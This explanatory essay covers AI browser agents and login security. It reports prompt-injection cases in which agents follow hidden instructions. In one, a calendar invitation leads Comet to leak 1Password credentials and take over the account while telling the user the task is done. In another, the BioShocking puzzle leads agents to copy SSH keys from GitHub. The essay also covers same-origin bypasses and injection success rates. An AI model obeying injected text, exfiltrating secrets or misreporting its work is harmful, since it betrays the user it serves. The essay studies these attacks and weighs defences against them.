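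The attacks work only while the extension is unlocked. In the default configuration the researchers observed, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the web vault. The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with injected instructions in its description. The user only has to ask Comet to deal with the meeting.

In the first attack, the agent opened the web vault, found a saved login, revealed its password and sent the username and password to a server the researchers controlled. It then went back to the calendar and reported that it had completed the task.

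In the second, the agent opened the account settings and changed the 1Password account's own password to one the researchers had chosen. The change required the current password, which the extension filled in. The agent then collected the account's email address and Secret Key and sent them out too. The user again saw only a harmless reply about the meeting.

### Why SRP made no difference

SRP protects against an attacker who is on the network or poses as one of the two parties. In these attacks, the client and server were both genuine, and the attacker never took part in a login. The extension may have signed the browser in by running SRP again or by passing on a session it already had, but either way, 1Password's own software was presenting the real customer's credentials to 1Password's own server.

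The encryption didn't help either, because the client has to decrypt the vault on the customer's device so that the customer can read it, and the agent reads the same page. In the first attack, the stolen password went from the vault to the page, then into the model context, and then to the attacker. Only the first step used a channel that SRP had helped to protect.

After the second attack, the server would accept the attacker's SRP login and reject the customer's. When a customer changes her password, the server replaces her verifier with one that matches the new password. The attacker has the new password, the Secret Key and the email address, so they can run SRP from their own computer and give a correct proof. The customer still has her Secret Key but knows only the old password, so her login fails.

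Many sites require the current password before a change like this, to confirm that the account's owner is at the keyboard. A password manager that fills in the password removes that confirmation, and replacing the form with a PAKE would not restore it. If rail.example required a fresh PAKE login before changing an email address, an agent could call its login function, and the component would supply a valid proof.

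### 1Password's position

Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, give the company's view that the problem is an "ecosystem-level risk" and does not break 1Password's cryptography, authentication model or vault design. Zenity Labs agrees that this is not a vulnerability specific to 1Password, and reports that the company had reached that conclusion by 24 November 2025.

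Hall and Sen also list limits that still apply when an agent misbehaves. The extension fills a login only on sites that match the saved address, and it has no command that exports a whole vault. It asks for confirmation before filling in credit card or contact details, and a web page can't hide or cover that prompt. Nobody can use the extension while it is locked.

The claim about cryptography is correct, but the listed limits would have done little against either attack. The check on the site's address controls where the extension types a password, but the agent read the stolen password from the vault's own page, without the extension typing it anywhere. The lack of an export command would slow an attacker, but Zenity Labs expects that an agent could open one entry after another the same way.

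### What would have stopped the attacks

In the second attack, multifactor login would have required the attacker to provide a second proof, such as a code from a phone, to log in from another computer. The agent could still have changed the password. Single sign-on, in which an employer's central login covers many services, would have kept the agent from changing the password without an administrator's approval.

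Neither would have prevented the first attack, in which the agent used a login that the customer had already completed. Like a PAKE, a second factor protects the start of a session. If the customer keeps their recovery codes in the vault, the agent can read those too, and the second factor may no longer protect their other accounts.

In response, 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in to the web vault and to require confirmation before the extension fills in a login. Perplexity responded by improving its detection of injected instructions, making the agent ask for confirmation more often, and letting users block the agent from chosen sites. The table shows how Zenity Labs assesses the main measures.

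| Measure | Theft of a stored password | Takeover of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | Still works | Agent changes the password, but the attacker can't log in |
| Single sign-on | Still works | Agent can't change the password without approval |
| No automatic sign-in, and confirmation before filling | Fails | Fails |
| Agent barred from 1Password's site | Fails | Fails |

The third row applies only if the customer has not opened the web vault herself. If she has signed in and left the page open, turning off automatic sign-in does not protect that session.

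These controls were optional when the researchers published their account. Automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still the defaults, and users had to list the sites they wanted to block. The people who most need the protection have probably never heard of the risk, so the defaults matter a good deal.

### Password resets and account recovery

An attacker can also take over an account by resetting its password, without learning the old one or using the victim's session for long. Almost every site with passwords lets customers replace a forgotten one, and this reset can't depend on a PAKE because the customer no longer knows the password it would check.

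Suppose the review on rail.example gets the traveller's agent to change her account's email address to the attacker's. The attacker then goes to rail.example on their own computer and requests a password reset. The site emails them a link, they choose a new password, and the site stores a new verifier. If rail.example uses a PAKE, the attacker's next login will pass it because they know the password that matches the new verifier.

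If the agent can read the traveller's inbox, injected instructions might also lead it to pass on a reset link or login code that the attacker has requested. The attacker could do this without setting up a fake site or guessing the password. The rail account's security then depends on the email account and on what the agent does there.

*SPIDES* (2026) describes a related leak on a test site modeled on a social network. A private message leads the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile. An attacker can then see which mailbox to target, though the leak alone doesn't give anyone control of the account.

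A site can make these routes safer without changing its login. It could notify the old address before accepting a new one, then wait a few days before allowing a reset through the new address. It could also require the customer to approve such changes on a device that the agent can't operate. A PAKE doesn't strengthen these precautions or make them less necessary.

### Secrets stored in a page

An account often contains a secret more useful than its login password. BioShocking, an attack that the browser-security company LayerX published on 29 June 2026, stole a secret from a file on a website.

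In a test by LayerX, a user visits a page with a puzzle and asks an agent to solve it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, which leads the agent to act as if ordinary rules don't apply. The agent eventually copies SSH login credentials from a file in the user's GitHub account and gives them to the puzzle's operator. The test file contained nothing of value, but the agent could have reached a real one the same way, because the user was logged in to GitHub.

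A PAKE login at GitHub would have protected the user's GitHub password, but the attack targeted SSH credentials, which were text on a page the user had permission to read. Keeping the GitHub password out of the model context would not have protected them either.

The attack worked on all six products that LayerX tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX reported it to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three vendors did not reply. LayerX does not say how many attempts it made, so the success rate on each product is unknown.

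### The separation between websites

In BioShocking, a page on one site obtained data from another. Browsers normally prevent this with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is roughly a site's address, and the policy stops a script from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. If the traveller has her bank open in one tab and a dubious shop in the next, the shop can't read her balance. The policy also applies within a page. An advertisement on rail.example often sits in a frame loaded from another company's server, and code in that frame can't read the booking around it.

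The same-origin policy restricts what one site's scripts can read from another site. An agent can get around it because it reads both sites' pages as the user does and can type what it reads on one into a form on the other. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) warned that an attacker could use an agent to reach any data or service that the user's browser can reach.

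Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with AI agents in January and February. They built test sites on separate domains and asked each agent to summarise pages, report what was in other tabs and frames, and enter text. Four of the products (ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could both read frames from other origins and act on a page. In these products, the separation between sites depends entirely on how well the agent resists injected instructions.

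The researchers carried out the full theft only on Atlas, where an outer page took data from a frame inside it and a frame took data from the page around it. The second case is more worrying because an ordinary site may carry a stranger's advertisement in a frame. On the other three products, the researchers found the necessary conditions but no injected text that worked. They had tried only simple injections because they were studying the browsers' design, not the models' resistance.

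Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read text in a password field, even though the screen showed only dots. If the traveller types her password into a form while such an agent is working, the password may enter the model's context without her giving it to the agent. Every product read pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in agent mode did so only after the user switched on a setting.

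An attacker may also want the agent to act on another site, not just read from it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a page that leads the agent to fill in and submit a form on another site under the user's login. They consider Claude for Chrome the most dangerous product for this because it can run its own code inside any page. They demonstrated that it can run such code, but again without a working injection.

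The agent's memory can also carry information across sites, even without injected instructions. Suppose the agent visits a phishing page that gives a false telephone number for the traveller's bank. Even if it recognises the page as phishing at the time, when she asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may remember the number but not where it came from.

According to the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner both work, the two had useful exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, while OpenAI and Perplexity declined their report and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say OpenAI declined because they had not shown a complete injection attack. The study does have that limit, but the design problem remains, since other researchers regularly publish injections that work.

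Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode were the three safer products, partly because they wouldn't type text into a page. That limit would stop an agent from leaking the traveller's booking through a form, but also from making the booking.

### Restoring the separation

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tries to restore the policy without giving up the agent's abilities. It reports that existing products often moved data between origins in ways the policy forbids, even when nobody was attacking them. As a remedy, the researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser. SOPGuard asks for approval before the agent sends data to an element on a different origin.

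*SPIDES* criticises this rule as both too strict and too lax. Many tasks require the agent to carry harmless data between sites, such as the name of a product the user wants to look up elsewhere, and prompting the user each time would be a nuisance. The rule also misses leaks within one site, such as the copied recovery address, which moves from the private setting to the public profile on the same social network. The proposed alternative tracks where information came from and marks the agent's context as untrusted once the agent has read something a stranger could have written.

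The second criticism is more serious for the traveller. Reviews and account settings on rail.example share an origin, so a rule about origins would not stop instructions in a review from getting the agent to change her email address.

Even a perfect barrier between sites would not stop every leak. *AgentTell* (2026) tests whether a site can infer private facts from an agent's choices, using 100 tasks with no injected instructions and no direct request for the secret. For example, the agent might see in the traveller's rail account that she holds a disabled person's railcard. If it then picks only step-free rooms on a hotel's site, the hotel can guess that she has a disability, even though she never told it.

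### Limits that don't depend on the model

The most reliable way to protect a site from a misled agent is to keep the agent away from it. Zenity Labs regards the option to bar chosen sites as the strongest of Perplexity's three measures, because it works regardless of what the agent has read. Claude for Chrome also blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks. But blocking protects only the sites on the list, so someone who had barred 1Password and her bank would still have been vulnerable to BioShocking unless she had also barred GitHub. And the traveller can't bar rail.example if she wants the agent to buy her ticket there.

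A milder measure is to give the agent a browser that isn't logged in to any accounts. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* describes such a browser, which Anthropic released for Claude in August 2026. It has no access to the user's accounts unless she enters her login details manually. An agent comparing timetables doesn't need her session, so injected instructions would have no session to misuse. She could log in only when she was ready to book, and only at rail.example.

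Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe Google's "Agent Origin Sets" for Chrome, which aim to restrict an agent to origins related to the user's request. If such a limit had worked in the Comet case, a request about a meeting would have covered the calendar but neither the password vault nor the researchers' server, so the agent could not have read the password or sent it to them. The protection depends on how Chrome decides which origins are related, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome does this or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

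Where the agent does need access, software can still require the user's approval for particular actions. If the model decides when to ask for approval, however, injected instructions may lead it not to ask. 1Password's confirmation appears in a separate pop-up that, according to Zenity Labs, the agent can't see, so a misled agent can't approve its own request. A login component for a PAKE could work the same way, giving a fresh proof for a change of email address only after the traveller had agreed.

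Prompts become less effective when there are too many. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often failed to notice warnings or act on them, and in which frequent permission requests led to less secure behaviour. The wording also matters. LayerX suggests telling the user that the agent is about to copy data from her GitHub repository, which would look odd to anyone who had only asked it to solve a puzzle. But a request to open the account page at rail.example would look normal during a booking, so a prompt there would have to name the new email address to be of much use.

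### How often injected instructions still work

Developers also train their models to ignore injected instructions, and the measured results have improved quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported tests with an automated attacker that adapted its text and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without additional safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's latest ones. The company still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

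Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists browser use among the areas where Opus 5 improved most.

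OpenAI published a similar figure on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones, which means 2.87% of indirect injections succeeded. The two companies used different tests, so comparing this rate with the other company's 2.0% doesn't show which model is safer.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two newer Anthropic models, reports a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection. The system card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on indirect injection. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

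No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random. They can keep changing their text until something works, then use it on everyone.

BioShocking shows how this can happen. Two months after Anthropic published the 1.4% figure, LayerX told Anthropic about an attack that worked on the company's Chrome extension. LayerX does not name the underlying model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a low average success rate for known attacks doesn't rule out a new attack that works well.

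Even a low success rate also matters over many attacks. If each attack on GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an agent that encountered 24 of them would have about an even chance of following at least one. An attacker who sent one invitation each to 10,000 users could expect about 287 successes. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a text that works on a model once is likely to work again. Results would therefore be less predictable, with some attackers failing completely and others succeeding almost every time.

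A PAKE limits an attacker to one password guess per run, and as long as the underlying cryptography holds, that limit also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. An injection rate, by contrast, describes only the attacks that the testers tried. No published result gives a similar limit for a model that reads untrusted text.

A model that resists injected instructions can still be deceived. Opus 4.8, which had the 5.5% rate in Gray Swan's test, did much worse in CredLeakBench, where it was following its user's instructions and failed by trusting the wrong page.

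The rates also don't measure how much damage a successful attack does. A test may count an agent that opens an irrelevant link the same as one that hands over a password vault. The damage to the traveller depends mostly on what her agent could reach at the time. If it was logged in only to rail.example, and the site required her own approval for payments and changes of address, the instructions in a review might leave her with a bad seat. If her password manager was unlocked in the same browser, the attacker might get into every account she has.

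## How does a PAKE compare with site-checked autofill and passkeys for agents?

No browser or website yet offers AI agents a PAKE login. Products for agents today mostly rely on site-checked autofill, in which a password manager fills in a password only when the page's address matches the one saved with it. The main alternative is the passkey, a key pair made for one website. Logging in with a passkey means signing a challenge instead of sending a password, so there is no password to steal.

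### 1Password for Claude

According to 1Password's August 2026 documentation, 1Password for Claude lets Claude log in to websites without seeing the user's passwords. The Claude desktop app must first pair with the 1Password desktop app. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature, which shows who published it, and accepts the app only if it is on a list of trusted partners and comes from Anthropic's verified developer account. The user confirms the pairing once. After that, each agent session gets its own cryptographic keys and can't see logins released to other sessions.

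If the traveller's agent needs to log in to rail.example, the login then works as follows:

1. The agent asks 1Password for access and can attach a short reason.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the traveller the request, with the matching logins already selected. She can approve it, choose another login or refuse.
3. The desktop app sends the approved login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension.
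4. The agent stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through.
5. The agent resumes and learns only whether the login succeeded. If it failed, the extension has already cleared the form.

Injected instructions may have shaped the agent's request, so 1Password treats everything in it as an unverified claim. It uses the request only to look up logins, and displays it as plain text so that it can't imitate 1Password's own prompt. The agent's stated reason could still mislead the traveller. If the agent has landed on rail-tickets.example and asks for her rail.example login, she may well approve. Whatever she or the model decides, the extension checks the page's address before it fills anything, so the fake site doesn't get her login.

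While the agent controls a tab, the extension also removes its own suggestions from the page, so the agent can't click on them. The extension keeps an approved login encrypted in memory and deletes it when the agent reports that the task is complete, or after nine hours at most.

1Password lists four risks it accepts. An attacker who already controls the user's Mac can interfere with these protections, and a compromised Claude app could send false requests, though the user would still have to approve them. The other two affect every user. Once the extension has submitted a password, the website and any script running on the page can read it. After login, only the agent product's own safeguards govern what the agent does on the site.

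### Other password managers

On 22 October 2026, the company announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the idea to other agents. According to 1Password (2026), the agent identifies itself with its own digital key, the user approves the request on her own device, and 1Password fills in the form. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) names Meta's Muse and SpaceX's Grok bot as the first agents, with Claude Duet among those expected later. 1Password notes on its product page that how often it asks for approval can vary, so the protection may differ between agents.

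None of these logins uses a PAKE with the website. 1Password runs SRP between its own apps and servers, but rail.example still receives the traveller's password through an ordinary form.

Bitwarden, another password manager, released an early test version of its Agent Access SDK in March 2026. The toolkit lets an agent request a login from a password manager over an encrypted connection. According to Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything*, the user approves the request, and a command then passes the login to another program as environment variables, named values a program receives when it starts.

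Whether the password reaches the model depends on how a developer uses the toolkit. If the password is passed to a program as an environment variable, it can stay out of the model's context, as long as the program doesn't print it. Bitwarden recommends this method in the project's GitHub description, *Agent Access*, and advises against giving sensitive credentials directly to language models. But an example skill (a set of instructions for an agent) listed on SkillsMP has the agent fetch the username, password and one-time code as readable text to sign in. In that case the encryption protects the password only on its way to the agent, which can then type it anywhere. Bitwarden calls the toolkit a very early alpha and recommends testing it with sample data.

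### How passkeys work

When the traveller creates a passkey for rail.example, her authenticator (the device or program that holds her keys) generates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, describe the exchange, which follows a set of specifications called FIDO2. A login takes four steps:

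1. The site sends a random challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, along with the address of the site.
3. The traveller approves the login, for example by entering a PIN or pressing a button.
4. The authenticator signs a response with the private key for that site, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

At rail-tickets.example, the browser gives the authenticator the fake site's address, and the authenticator has no key for that address. The traveller can't override this, however convincing the page looks. Each signature is also valid for only one challenge, so a copy can't be used for a later login.

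Under the definition in NIST's *Glossary*, a phishing-resistant login must keep both secrets and "valid authenticator outputs" from an impostor. An output is whatever the client sends to prove who the user is, such as a signature or a one-time code. A login that relies on a typed code is never phishing-resistant, because a fake site can pass the code on to the real one.

NIST recognises two ways to meet the definition. One ties the output to the site's name, and NIST's example is WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys. The other ties the output to the particular encrypted connection. NIST considers this more secure because it also stops an impostor who has obtained a certificate for the real site's name.

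A PAKE exchange can be relayed, so it can meet this definition only if it is tied to the site or the connection. NIST also requires the keys used for phishing resistance to have at least 112 bits of strength. Ordinary passwords are far weaker. Even sixteen random letters and digits provide only about 95 bits, so a random password of this kind would need nineteen characters.

### Keys made for agents

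An agent can't operate a passkey unattended, because every login requires a human gesture. NIST says the gesture is meant to make it harder for malware to use an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. An authenticator can't easily distinguish such malware from an agent that logs in overnight without asking. An agent buying a single train ticket could wait for the traveller to press the button.

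*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a passkey-like scheme that agents can use on their own. A separate program holds a different key for each service, in secure hardware where possible, and signs on the agent's behalf. The software that runs the model takes the service's address from the live TLS connection, as a browser does for a passkey. Injected instructions can make the model ask for a signature but can't control which site the signature is for.

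The user also signs, with her own passkey, a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date. The traveller's mandate might let the agent buy tickets at rail.example until Friday but require her approval for a new email address. The site checks the mandate before it issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key. If instructions injected into a review then led the agent to try to change her email address, the site would refuse until she approved that change on her phone.

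Ganesan applies the design to a 2025 incident in which a malicious post in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish what it found. The agent had a single token that gave it access to everything its user could reach. Ganesan judges that a mandate naming particular repositories would have contained the damage.

That judgement rests on incident reports, and nobody has tested it, because Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. The design also has known gaps. Injected instructions can still misuse whatever the mandate allows, so the traveller could end up on the wrong train. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. People may stop reading approval requests if they receive too many. Ganesan had coding agents in mind, which use services that already issue limited access tokens. A train company would first have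 to define its customers' actions precisely enough for a mandate to name them, which is probably more work than adding a new login.

### Hiding the password from the page

Site-checked autofill puts the password in the page, where any script can read it before the form is submitted. That includes scripts from an advertiser, a hacked code library or an attacker who has found a flaw in the site. Gautam and colleagues cite an analysis of 100,000 popular websites in which at least 2–3% of the pages had trackers that collected passwords, many of them probably by accident.

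*Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a way to close this gap without a PAKE. It builds on a 2014 proposal by Ben Stock and Martin Johns. The password manager fills in a random placeholder. When the browser sends the form, it replaces the placeholder with the real password after page scripts and other extensions have lost access to the request, but only if the destination and the form field match the saved login.

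The researchers built this into Firefox and Bitwarden and attacked it with their own scripts and extensions, which captured only placeholders. They also compared the modified browser with ordinary Firefox on 573 login pages, and the two sent identical login data on 554 of them (97%). The other sites processed the password in the page before sending it, for example by hashing it, which doesn't work with a placeholder. A password manager could keep a list of these sites and fill in passwords there as usual.

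Gautam and colleagues designed the system for people, but it should suit agents too. A model that read the page during the login, or saw a screenshot, would get only the placeholder, which is useless on any other site, so the agent could keep reading while the password manager worked. In 2025, browser team members told the researchers they were open to the idea but couldn't say when they would have time to build it.

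The group considered five designs in 2024, including a PAKE, which it rated the most secure but "likely a non-starter" because every website would have to add support. In that version, the password manager ran the protocol and then gave the browser a session cookie, so browsers didn't have to change. The group's 2025 paper moved the PAKE into the browser's interface, so browser makers and users would have to change as well. The 2024 version suits an agent better, because an agent doesn't need a new login screen, but websites would still have to support it.

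### Four ways to log in

The table compares the main methods. In the autofill and PAKE rows, a password manager holds the password and the model never sees it. The PAKE also includes the site's certificate in its calculation.

| Method | Look-alike address | Malicious script on the real page | Breach of the real site | Instruction to type the secret elsewhere | Instructions after login | Changes the site must make |
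|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password typed by the agent | Site can get the password | Script can read the password | Intruder can record passwords and guess from stolen hashes | Model may obey | No protection | None |
| Site-checked autofill | Nothing filled | Script can read the password during the fill | Intruder can record passwords and guess from stolen hashes | Model has no password | No protection | None |
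| PAKE run outside the page | No login, or one guess if the address check fails | Script can't read the password | Intruder can only guess from stolen verifiers | Model has no password | No protection | New login system and stored verifiers |
| Passkey | No key for that site | Script can't read the key but can misuse a login or registration | Intruder gets only a public key | Nobody has a secret to type | No protection | Passkey support |

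Autofill, PAKEs and passkeys all stop an ordinary look-alike site, but they differ when the address check goes wrong. A user can defeat site-checked autofill by adding the fake site to her saved login. Matching can also be looser than she expects. For example, 1Password offers a login saved for auth.example.com on support.example.com too, unless she turns on exact matching. If autofill makes a mistake, the wrong site gets the whole password, whereas a PAKE would give that site only one guess at it.

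A passkey has no such override, but it is tied only to the site's name. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate for rail.example could therefore relay a passkey login, but not a PAKE login tied to the genuine certificate. Such certificates are rare, and NIST accepts both kinds of binding.

Protection against a malicious script on the real page depends mostly on whether the login happens inside the page. 1Password for Claude submits the form immediately after filling it in, which gives a script less time to read the password but doesn't hide it. A PAKE run by the password manager never puts the password in the page.

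Passkeys give only partial protection against malicious scripts, because the page's own script starts the login. Scripts can't copy the private key, and 1Password points out that a script on a compromised page can steal only a single-use signature. But in tests by Gautam and colleagues, malicious scripts and extensions could also register the attacker's key in place of the user's, which would let the attacker log in repeatedly. The group built a defence into Firefox that hides the real values from the page and requires changing only two or three lines of code on the site's server. With that defence, a PAKE would have little advantage over a passkey against these attacks.

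An intruder who controls rail.example can read the traveller's bookings however she logs in, but the login method affects what else the intruder can steal. If the site receives passwords, the intruder can record them as customers log in and try them on other sites. With a PAKE, the intruder has to guess passwords and test them against the stolen verifiers, which is hopeless if the password is long and random. With passkeys, the intruder gets only public keys, which can't be used to test password guesses.

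Autofill and PAKEs keep the password from the model, so the model can't follow an instruction to type it elsewhere. The traveller could still paste the password into the agent's chat herself, but a passkey avoids this because there is no password to paste.

All four methods do equally badly once the agent is logged in, because the approvals in 1Password for Claude and the gesture for a passkey cover only the login. Ganesan's mandates would help at that stage, but they supplement the login rather than replace it, and a site could in principle combine them with a PAKE.

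Autofill came first because, as the last column shows, it works with the forms that sites already have. NIST also requires sites that follow its guidelines to allow it. To use a PAKE, rail.example would need a new login system and, normally, each customer's password once more to produce a verifier. Passkeys also require work from the site, but browsers already support them. Gautam and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger websites had adopted passkeys but the vast majority of sites had not.

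### Does an agent need a password?

Unlike autofill, a PAKE never gives the site the password. It also lets people keep their existing passwords, which passkeys would replace. The traveller could still type hers into a trusted app on a borrowed computer, while her agent used the same password at home.

PAKEs exist to protect passwords that people can remember and attackers can guess. An agent's software can store a long random key instead, which makes much of the PAKE protocol unnecessary.

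SRP and OPAQUE turn the password into a private key at each login. Software that can store secrets could skip the password and keep a private key from the start, which is close to what a passkey does. As with a PAKE, the site receives nothing it could reuse. There is also no longer a password for a fake site, or a thief with the site's records, to guess.

A separate key also helps when a person and an agent share an account. If both use the same password, the traveller can't shut out the agent without changing her password, and rail.example can't easily tell which of them changed the email address. In Ganesan's design, the agent has its own credential linked to her account, which she can revoke separately.

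The second advantage is stronger, because many people will keep their passwords for years. Some passkeys can be copied to a person's other devices, which helps if she loses her phone, but not if she is at a library computer without a device of her own. Sites may therefore keep a password login as a fallback, which attackers can target. A PAKE could protect that login if the site also removed the ordinary password form. This is a good reason to use a PAKE for people, but agents don't need the fallback, so it is a weak reason to use one for them.

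For a company that is going to rebuild its login anyway, passkeys are the better choice, because its human customers can already use them in their current browsers. Most sites will probably not rebuild anything soon, and on those sites an agent can realistically either type the password or have a password manager fill it in. The placeholder design would make filling by the password manager considerably safer, and browser makers could add it without waiting for the train company.
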